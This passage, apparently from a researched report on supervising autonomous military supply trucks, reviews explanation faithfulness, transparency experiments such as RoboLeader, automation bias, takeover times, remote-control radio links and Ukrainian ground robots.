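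*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) examined this problem in driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning had little effect on the quality of the plans, but removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The reasoning was apparently more a by-product than a cause of the plans. Scout AI's models may behave differently, but a buyer should ask for the same test before treating the models' explanations as evidence of how they plan.

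A wrong explanation can be worse than none. A supervisor who believes the message about the ditch would naturally steer the truck around the dark band. But if glare caused the halt, the truck will halt again a few metres further on because it is still facing the sun. Engineers can check the explanation by editing the recording, as in the shadow case. If they remove the dark band and the truck still halts, the explanation was wrong.

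Researchers are also trying to read a network's internal activity directly. This might eventually show why a truck stopped without relying on the explanation its software generates, but current methods only partly explain what a large network is doing.

### Standard messages between modules

The Army's earlier plan to reduce its dependence on vendors was to divide the software into modules with standard connections. Mills describes two parts of this plan. The Interoperability Profile (IOP) defines the messages and hardware connections between the major subsystems of an uncrewed vehicle. ROS-M, a military version of the open-source Robot Operating System, was to provide a library of autonomous behaviours in a non-proprietary format. The Army could then replace one company's module without buying a whole new vehicle.

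Standard messages help an audit too. Suppose the perception module wrongly sends "negative obstacle, 12 metres ahead, confidence 0.81", and a tenth of a second later the planner sends "stop". From these two messages, an investigator can tell that the planner responded correctly and that the mistake happened in perception. The perception message is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because the planner acted on it. But it contains only the module's conclusion, so the investigator still cannot tell whether the module reacted to a shadow, a puddle or a dirty lens. The 0.81 is also the module's own estimate of its confidence, which may be badly calibrated.

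How much the messages reveal also depends on how the software is divided into modules. Separate perception, planning and steering modules leave a message at each step, while a single network that converts camera images into steering commands has no intermediate "ditch" message to record. According to Scout AI, Fury's mission planner operates above the driving software, which it leaves unchanged, and sends each vehicle instructions in that vehicle's own format. A recording of those instructions would show that the truck was told to go to a waypoint, but not why it halted on the way. The commander approves Fury's plan beforehand, but the plan doesn't cover how the truck will respond to a particular shadow.

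The Army has since moved away from owning the modules. It had developed its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel, which its engineers could presumably inspect in full. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, confirmed in December 2025 that the Army had ended the Kernel, according to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). Miller planned to show companies a new "autonomy reference architecture" instead. It is unclear how much of the IOP or ROS-M will remain in the new architecture.

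Open interfaces remain a priority. The U.S. Army's *Army advances historic, first 'Right to Integrate' hackathon* (2026) reports that more than 50 companies brought equipment to Fort Carson, Colorado, in May 2026 and opened their programming interfaces so that their systems could exchange data. Future contracts are to require documented interfaces and modular designs. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army, Defense Firms Launch ‘Right to Integrate’ Hackathon Initiative*, Miller warned that companies that refused would be shut out, and that this would be "especially true for autonomous systems". Ceder's *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026) reports that after the effort ended in August, the Army said it had proved that systems from different vendors could exchange data in real time.

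A vendor could meet all these requirements and still withhold its weights, training data and test results, so the Army would have to ask for those separately. Open interfaces do make some experiments easier. Engineers could feed the forest recording to perception modules from two companies and compare their output messages. If one module reports a ditch where the other reports flat ground, the engineers know which part of the recording to examine. If both report a ditch, it may be real, or both modules may have mistaken a shadow for a ditch because their training data included too few shadows.

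## Experiments on showing supervisors the machine's reasoning

Even if the vendor adds a display that gives the true reason for every halt, the supervisor still has to read the reason and notice when it is a bad one. The Army Research Laboratory has spent years testing how well people do this, mostly with students and simulated vehicles. Its experiments, and later ones elsewhere, show that seeing the machine's reasons can help a great deal, but some kinds of extra detail make people's decisions worse.

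### What a transparent message contains

Much of this research uses the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the laboratory published in 2014. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, explain that it builds on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, which has three parts: perceiving what is around you, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. The SAT model sets out what a machine should show its user to support each part. Suppose a convoy's route-planning software wants to leave the main road. Its message could grow as follows:

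- Level 1, what the machine is doing: "Turning onto the river road at the next junction."
- Level 2, why: "Possible roadside bomb on the main road, 2 km ahead."
- Level 3, what it expects to happen: "Arrival 12 minutes late. 80 percent chance that the ford is passable. Rain may have raised the water."

Levels 1 and 2 cover the first two questions of an audit, what the vehicle is doing and why. Level 3 covers what it will do next, which a supervisor needs for legible control. But the model does not specifically require the machine to show who gave the instruction or how anyone could check the answers. If a corporal at the junction had ordered the detour, the message could omit the corporal and still be complete at all three levels.

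Researchers also disagree about what "transparency" means. Some use the word for what the machine displays and others for what the operator understands. The two can differ because an operator may read a complete message and misunderstand it.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

The experiments mainly test whether transparency reduces *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. A closely related problem is *complacency*, monitoring a machine too little because of too much trust in it. Wright and colleagues list inexperience, a high workload and a consistently reliable machine among the causes of complacency. The remedy is *trust calibration*, trusting a machine about as much as its performance deserves, so that a supervisor accepts a truck's good recommendations and rejects its bad ones.

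The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The British inquiry into the first case found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

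Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The computer's criteria for classifying missiles were too broad, and the crew got no reply when they checked for the Tornado's electronic identification signal. The crew therefore had a stated reason to fire and a check that seemed to support it. A supply-truck supervisor will often have more than a minute to decide, but could also be given a wrong reason and a faulty way of checking it.

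### The RoboLeader experiments

Wright and colleagues used RoboLeader, software that manages a team of robots for a human supervisor, to test the effect of stated reasons. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy made up of their own crewed vehicle, a UGV and a drone. Icons on a map marked possible dangers on the planned route, such as a roadside bomb, a sniper or dense fog. A commander sent text messages confirming some dangers and reporting that others had cleared. As the convoy approached a marked area, RoboLeader recommended a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it.

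Each participant completed three missions of about 30 minutes each. RoboLeader made six recommendations per mission, two of which were wrong. Participants always had enough information to choose correctly without RoboLeader, but they also had to search the camera pictures for threats and answer questions from the commander, and some messages on their screens were meant for other units.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of message. The first only recommended a detour. The second added the reason, for example "due to Potential IED" (an improvised explosive device, or homemade bomb). The third also gave the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report of the danger. The researchers told participants what this number meant but not how to use it.

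Sixty people completed each of the two experiments, 20 for each kind of message. The participants came from the University of Central Florida and the surrounding area and were 21 years old on average. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers only on the current route. In the second, it also showed dangers on the detour, and the messages that gave reasons listed every danger on both routes and how heavily RoboLeader had weighted it.

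The table gives the average for each group. The last column is the time from the alert to the participant's decision when RoboLeader was wrong.

| Map shows | Message | Wrong detours accepted (of 6) | Right detours rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | No reason | 3.25 | 0.75 | 14.1 | 7.6 s |
| Current route | Reason | 1.14 | 0.93 | 15.9 | 7.2 s |
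| Current route | Reason and hours | 2.65 | 0.34 | 14.7 | 7.9 s |
| Both routes | No reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 11.1 s |
| Both routes | Reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 11.5 s |
| Both routes | Reason and hours | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.3 s |

(For the first experiment, an earlier table in the same study gives overall decision times of only 3 to 4 seconds. These are shorter than its averages for correct and incorrect decisions alike, so they are probably an error. The times here come from its later comparison of the two experiments.)

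In the first experiment, participants who got no reason accepted 54 percent of the wrong detours, about what they would have accepted by guessing. Those who got only a reason accepted 19 percent, and those who got a reason and the hours accepted 44 percent. The group that got only a reason did significantly better than either of the others. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong detours, six had received no reasons.

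This is probably because the reason told participants what to check. Someone who reads "Potential IED" can look for the commander's latest message about the bomb, while someone who sees only a recommendation must first work out which of many messages matters. The reason didn't slow participants down or significantly change their workload ratings, so reasons this short should not reduce the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

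Wright and colleagues treated fast decisions as a possible sign of complacency, but the times are hard to interpret. People who got only a reason took 6.1 seconds on average to accept a wrong detour, compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups, yet they made this mistake least often. A quick decision could mean that the person didn't think, or that the reason made the choice look easy. The average is also imprecise, because only 11 people in the reason-only group made the mistake.

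The instructions may have made participants seem more complacent than they were. In the first experiment, the researchers told them that the detour was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting an unnecessary detour could seem harmless. A real convoy would burn more fuel on the detour and might spend longer in view of enemy drones. All three groups had the same instructions, so the instructions don't explain the differences between groups, but they are a reason not to treat 54 percent as a general rate of automation bias.

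### When the supervisor knows both routes

Participants in the second experiment were more inclined to reject detours in general. They accepted only 15 to 25 percent of the wrong detours, which made them appear much less complacent, but they also rejected 26 to 32 percent of the right ones, up from 3 to 8 percent in the first experiment. They averaged about 13.3 correct decisions out of 18, while a person who accepted every recommendation would have made 12. They also took roughly 50 percent longer to decide than participants in the first experiment.

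Stated reasons made almost no difference here. Participants accepted an average of 1.00 wrong detours without them and 0.90 with them. They could see the dangers on both routes, so the reasons mostly repeated what was on the map. The group without reasons accepted only one wrong detour in six, which also left less room for improvement. With 20 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only a fairly large effect, so reasons may have helped a little.

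The two experiments differ in more than the amount of information participants saw. Wright and colleagues point out that participants in the second experiment saw one piece of information about the current route and two about the detour, which gave them more grounds for rejecting the detour. The explanations were also longer and included the weights. A fairer test would show the same number of dangers on each route and keep the explanations equally long.

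For a convoy, the first experiment is probably more relevant when the supervisor has only the truck's report, and the second when a drone has already filmed both roads. In the second case, a long explanation may be little use, and a short message about the one danger that decided the choice of road might help the supervisor more.

### Why the hours did harm

Showing people a report's age made their decisions worse, which is surprising because it should help them judge conflicting reports. If RoboLeader reported a bomb six hours ago and the commander reported the road clear ten minutes ago, the commander's message should prevail.

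The data give little support to Wright and colleagues' prediction that the extra detail would overload people. In the first experiment, the group that saw the hours rated its workload at 61 out of 100, compared with 65 for each of the other groups, and the difference was not significant. The researchers acknowledge that something more complex than high workload may have been going on.

Ambiguity is a better explanation. Nobody had told participants whether a four-hour-old report of a bomb was still worth acting on, and those who weren't sure may have deferred to RoboLeader. The number may also have made the message look more thorough than it was. Participants may also have shifted their attention away from the route decisions. The researchers suspect this because the same group was better at answering questions about what the convoy had passed, such as the number of dump trucks.

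A lead crew can estimate from the age of a truck's position report how far the truck may have moved, but they can't judge from the age of a four-hour-old bomb report whether it is still current. A display could show this, for example by marking a report "superseded" when a newer message covers the same stretch of road. The experiments did not test this, but it would remove the ambiguity that seems to have caused the trouble.

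Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which message worked best. On a scale of trust and usability from 20 to 140, participants in the first experiment rated RoboLeader 104 without reasons, 95 with reasons, and 107 with reasons and hours. The group that made the best decisions gave the lowest rating, perhaps because the reasons helped its members see RoboLeader's mistakes. An army that chooses a display by asking soldiers which one they trust could easily choose the wrong one.

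### Reasons that make people agree

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports almost the opposite pattern in an Australian experiment. For each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The best choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could spot the vehicle. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. In half the missions, participants also saw graphs of how the software had scored each vehicle, and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

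With the graphs, participants accepted more of the software's correct recommendations, made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload, but they did not reject more of the incorrect recommendations. The graphs made them more accurate overall and also more inclined to agree with the software.

Seeing RoboLeader's reasons helped people reject wrong advice but did not increase their acceptance of right advice. This is partly because acceptance had little room to rise. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people who were not shown the reasons already accepted 94 percent of the right detours.

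The other part is probably how hard it was to check the machine. To catch RoboLeader's mistake, a participant had to compare one stated danger with one message from the commander. In the Australian task, the mistake might be a wrong number or a missing rain symbol above one of several bars, and participants had at most 25 seconds to find it. Even finding an error did not prove the recommendation wrong, because a tenth of the right recommendations contained errors too small to change the result. Under these conditions, a detailed graph may mostly reassure people that the software has done its work.

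Other results also conflict. Tatasciore and colleagues cite two earlier experiments from their own group in which transparency made people more inclined to agree, and one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which it made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. According to Military Embedded Systems, however, the Army laboratory reported that in another series of its experiments, operators with a more transparent agent were better at both accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

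A supervisor's overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a truck makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A new display raises the supervisor's acceptance of the right ones from 80 to 90 percent, but the supervisor accepts four of the ten wrong ones with or without it. The supervisor now makes nine more correct decisions, which is a real gain if each needless refusal delays the truck by ten minutes. But if a wrong recommendation can send the truck onto a mined road, the four wrong acceptances matter more.

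### What "somewhat confident" should mean

Tatasciore and colleagues also showed about half of their participants a confidence label with each recommendation. Recommendations labelled "highly confident" were right 90 percent of the time, and those labelled "somewhat confident" were right 60 percent of the time. The labels did not improve overall accuracy. When participants saw "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the wrong recommendations but also more of the right ones, and these effects roughly cancelled out. The graphs did not help participants use the labels better.

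Confidence information did help pilots deal with ice forming on their aircraft in an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter (2006). Tatasciore and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to how accurate low-confidence advice was. In the study of pilots, it was right only 25 percent of the time, so rejecting it was usually correct.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Assume that there are two options and that high- and low-confidence advice are equally common:

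| Advice is right | Accept all advice | Reject low-confidence advice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (high), 60% (low) | 75% correct | 65% correct |
| 89% (high), 25% (low) | 57% correct | 82% correct |

Rejecting advice when the machine seems unsure lowers performance by ten percentage points in the first case and raises it by 25 in the second. A supervisor who sees only the word "somewhat" cannot tell which case applies.

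When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the supervisor must consider that difference as well as the exact percentage. If accepting a wrong detour is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the supervisor should accept only when the machine is more than about 91 percent likely to be right (10 ÷ 11). By that standard, the supervisor should reject even the advice that Tatasciore and colleagues labelled "highly confident". A more useful display might combine the confidence with the stakes, for example by prompting a closer check whenever a detour uses a road that engineers have not cleared.

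### After the robot makes a mistake

The Army laboratory also studied the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot that accompanies an infantry squad. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* compares four displays that participants used to follow a simulated squad and its robot along a route with obstacles. Participants trusted the robot most and kept track of the situation best when the display showed all three SAT levels, including the predicted outcome.

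Predictions were less helpful in the experiment reported in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015). Participants had to guide soldiers through a city without letting them run out of energy, and later had to manage a robot's fuel and battery as well. Participants given the most information, including predictions, disagreed on which source was best, and many preferred sources that were unsuitable for the mission. In this group, those who failed the mission took longer to decide than those who succeeded.

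These results are compatible if the value of a prediction depends on whether people know how to use it. The prediction "the ford may be too deep" directly helps a supervisor decide whether to take the river road, but a supervisor given forecasts for energy, fuel and battery must still work out which will run out first.

A third squad-robot study, by Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, examined what happens when a transparent robot makes mistakes. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the results. Participants watched simulated squads cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, which the robot sometimes misunderstood. Participants who had seen an error trusted the robot less and rated it less reliable, however much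 of its reasoning it had shared. If the robot made no more errors, their reliability ratings slowly recovered, but these participants remained less sure of their own judgement of it.

The robot explained its actions, reasons and expected outcomes in every trial, and in some trials it also explained the underlying logic. Adding that logic to an already fairly detailed explanation did no more to protect trust. Because every trial included explanations, the study doesn't show that a robot without them would have done equally well.

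The fall in trust may also have been reasonable. If a robot makes one error in ten events, the simplest estimate of its error rate is 10 percent. After 20 more events without an error, the estimate is still about 3 percent. A careful observer's trust ratings should therefore recover slowly, and a display that restored trust sooner could make calibration worse.

For a supply convoy, this suggests that explanations won't make up for frequent false halts. A supervisor who has seen a truck stop five times for shadows it mistook for ditches will probably doubt its sixth report of a ditch, even if the message gives an excellent reason.

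### Professional operators

Differences in task and display explain the disagreement between RoboLeader and the Australian experiment better than expertise does, since both used mostly students. Professionals might still respond differently from students, because they know what normally happens and may notice sooner when a reason makes no sense.

In a 2024 experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, 34 professional ship navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Tatasciore and colleagues count it among several experiments with experts, in fields including nuclear plant control and the movement of soldiers, that generally support transparency. They also cite it as a reason for care when decisions are urgent, as they can be in convoys. A navigator may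 have minutes to read a display before two ships come close, but the lead crew in the crater example had about one second.

An earlier systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) was similarly positive. According to slides from DNV (2023), a Norwegian company that certifies ships, the review found a "promising effect" on operators' performance without extra mental workload, both for people who respond to a machine's proposals and for people who supervise the machine.

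Most of the experiments with students test only how people judge a machine's proposal. RoboLeader alerted the participant, proposed a detour and waited for an answer, so the participant was *in* the loop. The supervisor of a leader-follower convoy is mostly *on* the loop and has to notice problems without a prompt, and even a good explanation can't help a supervisor who isn't looking at the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues make a related point, that experts often monitor automation and step in when necessary instead of judging one proposal at a time.

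### From students to soldiers under fire

The student experiments can show that one display leads to better decisions than another. Participants in the RoboLeader experiment did not choose which messages they saw, so differences in skill or motivation are unlikely to explain why adding a short reason to the messages cut wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds. This is good evidence that adding reasons is worth trying with soldiers.

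The experiments cannot show how often soldiers would accept a wrong detour. RoboLeader's participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge each alert, but the simulation then paused until they decided. A real convoy keeps moving while the operator decides, or stops where the enemy can see it. The participants were students who were not under fire, and their wrong answers had no consequences for anyone. The researchers excluded five people who fell asleep during the two experiments, which was sensible for comparing messages but removed the clearest cases of people who had stopped supervising.

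Combat could change the results in either direction. A frightened soldier may not read beyond the first word of a message, which would reduce the benefit of a stated reason. A driver who has used the road for months may know that a reported bomb is only an old wreck, and would benefit more from a stated reason than a student would. The researchers also wrote RoboLeader's reasons. If a truck's software produces convincing explanations that don't match the real causes of its actions, they could increase automation bias.

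Field exercises are closer to real conditions. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, measured trust within crews that operated crewed and uncrewed vehicles together at Fort Carson in 2020, including during live-fire gunnery. The crews did not face enemy fire, however. Trust ratings are also an imperfect substitute for counting how many of the machine's mistakes operators accept, as the RoboLeader results show.

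A machine that is almost always right is the hardest condition to reproduce. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, which gave participants plenty of practice at catching its mistakes. If a truck's recommendations were wrong once in a hundred, each participant would need 50 hours in the simulator to see six wrong ones at RoboLeader's pace of six recommendations every half hour. By then, they would have accepted hundreds of good recommendations and might have stopped reading the reasons.

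## Stopping a vehicle, taking over and losing the radio link

A supervisor will sometimes have to stop a truck or take over from its software, however good the software's explanations are. An intervention has five steps. The supervisor notices a problem, understands it and decides what to do, then the radio link carries the command and the truck executes it. The truck keeps moving throughout unless it has already stopped by itself.

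### From alert to standstill

Researchers have measured how quickly people take over mainly with drivers behind the wheel of self-driving cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time ran from the alert, or from the hazard if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) warn against planning around the mean, because some drivers take much longer.

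A driver can also touch the brake before understanding what is happening. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite research in which visually distracted drivers needed about 7 seconds to regain awareness of the situation. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* describes an experiment in which people needed to watch between 7 and 20 seconds of video of a three-lane road to reproduce the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge their relative speeds. A remote supervisor may well need longer, since they can't feel the truck move or look out of its side window.

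Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 40 km/h when its sensors detect possible damage to a bridge 200 metres ahead. It alerts the supervisor but drives on until it receives an order. The table compares a spoken alert, "possible bridge damage, 200 metres", with a silent warning icon with no explanation.

| Part | Spoken alert with reason | Silent icon, no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 s (11 m) | 2.4 s (27 m) |
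| Understand | 7 s (78 m) | 20 s (222 m) |
| Decide | 1 s (11 m) | 3 s (33 m) |
| Send (picture and command) | 0.4 s (4 m) | 0.4 s (4 m) |
| Execute (brake to a halt) | 2.8 s (15 m) | 2.8 s (15 m) |
| Total | 12 s (about 120 m) | 29 s (about 300 m) |

With the spoken alert, the truck stops about 80 metres short of the bridge. With the icon, the supervisor's order comes too late.

The extra 1.4 seconds for noticing the icon is the difference Zhang and colleagues found between purely visual alerts and alerts with sound or vibration, though only a few studies compared them. The 7 and 20 seconds are the ends of the range for understanding a road scene. Those experiments didn't vary whether the car gave a reason, so using the upper end for the icon is an assumption. The link delay comes from the self-driving company Motional, whose vehicles take 0.3 seconds to send information to an assistant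 and 0.08 seconds to receive a reply, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The braking figure assumes the same 4 metres per second squared as in the crater example. The remaining values are guesses.

When the truck gives no reason, the time needed to understand the problem grows most, because the supervisor has to work it out from a camera picture instead of reading a one-sentence explanation. Deciding also takes longer, since a supervisor who isn't sure what is wrong has more options to consider. The link delay matters least here, although it matters a great deal in remote driving.

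The supervisor can avoid most of the delay by pressing stop first and investigating afterwards. If pressing stop takes the average 2.72 seconds, the truck travels only about 50 metres. Stopping first is a good habit on a training area, but within range of enemy drones a needless halt may be more dangerous than the bridge.

No habit helps if the alert comes too late. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving the lane. A truck at 40 km/h covers less than 7 metres in that time. The truck has to handle such problems itself, and many civilian vehicles are designed on this assumption. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the usual sequence, in which the vehicle notifies the remote operator while it is already bringing itself to a safe state,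 typically a standstill. The operator then connects, assesses the situation and takes over. If the operator responds slowly, the vehicle travels no further but stands still for longer.

### Halts without an explanation

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, found that people who see a stationary vehicle and no reason for the stop tend to act rather than wait. In their study, 24 participants watched three, five, seven or nine simulated self-driving cars on one large screen for 15 minutes at a time. The cars stopped often, usually for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights. Participants had to spot the ones that were stuck and pass them to another operator.

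Each car's section of the screen showed its camera picture, a timer of how long it had been stopped, and a short message such as "Stopped In Congestion". After 10 seconds, the border normally turned amber to show that the car had detected the delay. When the researchers left out the amber border, participants intervened more, both when the car needed help and when it did not. They also intervened more the longer a car stood still (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops averaged 45 seconds, and nothing on the screen showed whether the passengers were making progress.

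A truck being unloaded at a delivery point would look much the same. A supervisor who can't see the soldiers lifting crates may send the truck off with half its load still aboard. A message reading "unloading, 12 of 20 crates" might prevent this, if someone or something counts the crates.

The text messages had the strongest effect. Participants intervened 92 percent of the time when a car sent a request for help and held back 94 percent of the time when it did not. Bogg and Birrell therefore suggest that a car should send a reassuring message when it is performing as expected and none when it is uncertain. This seems risky for a military truck, which also sends no message when it has lost its radio link. The supervisor would have to guess whether a silent truck was uncertain or out of contact.

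*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), which reports the main results of the same experiment, found that people watching only three cars tended to micromanage them. People monitored best with five to seven cars. Unlike most convoy supervisors, the participants never had to solve the problems they found.

### What each control needs from the link

A supervisor who decides to intervene may have four controls, which make very different demands on the radio link:

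| Control | Effect | What the link must carry |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The truck brakes at once and stays put until someone resets it | A very short message, within a fraction of a second |
| Pause | The truck halts at a suitable place and can resume on command | Two short messages, "pause" and later "resume" |
| Route change | The truck drives to new points by itself | A short list of points and a confirmation; a few seconds' delay is usually acceptable |
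| Remote driving | A soldier steers and brakes | Continuous video one way and continuous commands the other, with little delay |

An emergency stop needs the least radio capacity of any command, but it is also the command whose loss matters most. Engineers can have the supervisor's station send a short "keep going" signal several times a second, and the truck brakes if it receives no signal for one second. The stop button then works even under jamming, because pressing it just ends the signal, but an enemy with a jammer can also stop the truck. If the truck instead stops only when it receives a "stop" message, jamming won't stop it, but the supervisor can't stop it either while the link is jammed.

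The truck still drives itself when a supervisor changes its route, so a route change can work over a poor link. It can still go wrong if the supervisor misreads the scene. Self-driving companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would reject unsafe advice from remote assistants. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

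*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to divide the work between operator and vehicle, in the range between a route change and full remote driving. In *direct control*, the operator sends steering and speed commands, which makes the vehicle sensitive to delay and lost data. In *shared control*, the vehicle overrules commands that would cause a collision, but it still needs a good link. In *trajectory guidance*, the operator draws a path and the vehicle follows it. In one simulation, this handled delay better than direct control but took longer.

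*Perception modification* is the most interesting option for the truck that mistook a shadow for a ditch. The operator corrects the vehicle's picture of its surroundings, in this case by deleting the false ditch, and the vehicle drives on by itself. In the one study that compared the two, this was less mentally demanding than direct control. To do this well, however, the operator needs the raw sensor data, and sending it takes more link capacity than sending a route change. If the operator deletes a ditch that is real, the truck may drive into it.

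Remote operators cannot fix some failures. Brecht and colleagues reproduce a count of 2,629 times that self-driving test cars in California gave up control, from reports covering about a year to November 2021. About 79 percent had causes that a remote operator could in principle work around, such as a missed object or a badly planned path. At least 10 percent were actuator or software failures, which someone has to repair.

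### Driving through a late, blurred picture

Delay makes remote driving difficult because the soldier reacts to an old picture. Suppose a truck drifts to the right. The soldier steers left, sees no response and steers further left. By the time the picture shows the turn, the truck has gone too far left, and the soldier overcorrects to the right. Automatic steering can have the same problem. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) tested a camera-based lane-keeping controller in simulation and found that its performance worsened, but not in proportion to the delay.

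A driver can learn to allow for a constant delay by steering early, but a changing one is harder to anticipate. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites evidence that the varying delay of LTE, the 4G mobile network, can make remote driving worse. A link therefore can't be judged by its average delay alone. *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The companies that gave figures reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Most of these companies don't drive their cars remotely, and delays this long may be acceptable for giving advice.

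Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey (2026), an operator can begin only from a standstill, after a check of the connection, and the car will not exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training. Both companies keep remote driving slow even though their networks are much better than those of an army under attack.

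When bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry each second) is low, the system has to send fewer or blurrier pictures. At five pictures a second, a truck moves 2.2 metres between pictures at 40 km/h, but only 0.6 metres at 10 km/h. Pultarova reports in *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* that a satellite terminal on a Ukrainian ground robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second. Poor video limits the robots to about 10 km/h, so they can take two hours to cross a 20-kilometre zone where drones hunt them, twice as long as they would at 20 km/h.

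Even with a good link, an operator may not see enough to drive a vehicle quickly. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a former US Marine bomb-disposal technician, recalls spending almost forty minutes driving a robot down a shallow ravine in Afghanistan in 2013. None of its four cameras gave a clear view from above of what the tracks were about to hit, so he stopped every few metres to switch between them while the rest of his team waited in the open.

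### How Ukrainian ground robots stay in contact

Ukraine has more experience of this than any other country, and its units use several links because each one fails in different conditions:

- Direct radio is simple, but jamming, hills and buildings can cut it. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes analogue radio as highly susceptible to jamming, which is why most units are trying to move to networks that pass data between several nodes, known as mesh networks.
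- Starlink satellite terminals work far beyond the horizon. Trees and bad weather weaken the signal, and the terminals need GPS to locate themselves, so heavy jamming can disconnect them completely.
- Mobile-phone networks provide another channel where there is coverage.
- Fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed, but its length limits the robot's range and shrapnel can cut it. In the spring of 2025, developers were still working out how to keep cables from snagging on rocks and plants, as Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) reported.
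- Airborne relays carry radio signals over obstacles. Pultarova describes tethered drones 150 metres up that extend the range on the ground from a couple of kilometres to more than 40.

A company of the 92nd Assault Brigade combines most of these. According to CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline*, one of its robots has 16 connection points and switches automatically to the best link. The typical range is about 7 kilometres.

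The company's commander, Eugene, also helped another unit that relied on Starlink alone. Its robot was carrying a wounded soldier across 1.7 kilometres of exposed ground, and the connection dropped every five metres. The trip took two and a half hours. The robot survived, but Eugene said that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

His figure is one commander's estimate for an unusually bad link. Nobody appears to have published the share of ground robots that Ukraine loses to link failure. An officer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions, but he blamed drones and rough terrain. For Rivero's team, the most common cause of failure was losing contact with the robot. The causes are also hard to separate, because if a robot loses its link, stops and is then hit by a drone,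 a unit could reasonably attribute the loss to either the link or the drone.

It is also unclear how ground robots compare with flying drones. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam, while a specialist known as Flash told Euromaidan Press, in *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*, that they work in a much more difficult environment. They may both be right, since a hill that blocks a jammer's signal can also block the operator's.

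One decision far from the front can also cut the link to many robots at once. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports that after losing access to Starlink, Russian forces had to control their ground robots from nearby with handheld consoles. This exposed the soldiers the robots were supposed to protect.

Greater autonomy would reduce dependence on links, yet soldiers still drive most of these robots remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that their autonomous abilities are increasing but tend to cover specific tasks. The difficulty of the driving is probably a large part of the reason. Eugene's crews work at night, with one soldier driving and another navigating. Because jamming has disabled GPS, they steer by trees, towers and roads, often with the help of video from a drone overhead. Software that could do all this reliably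 would be hard to build, and it would have to run on a machine that costs about $10,000 and may not come back.

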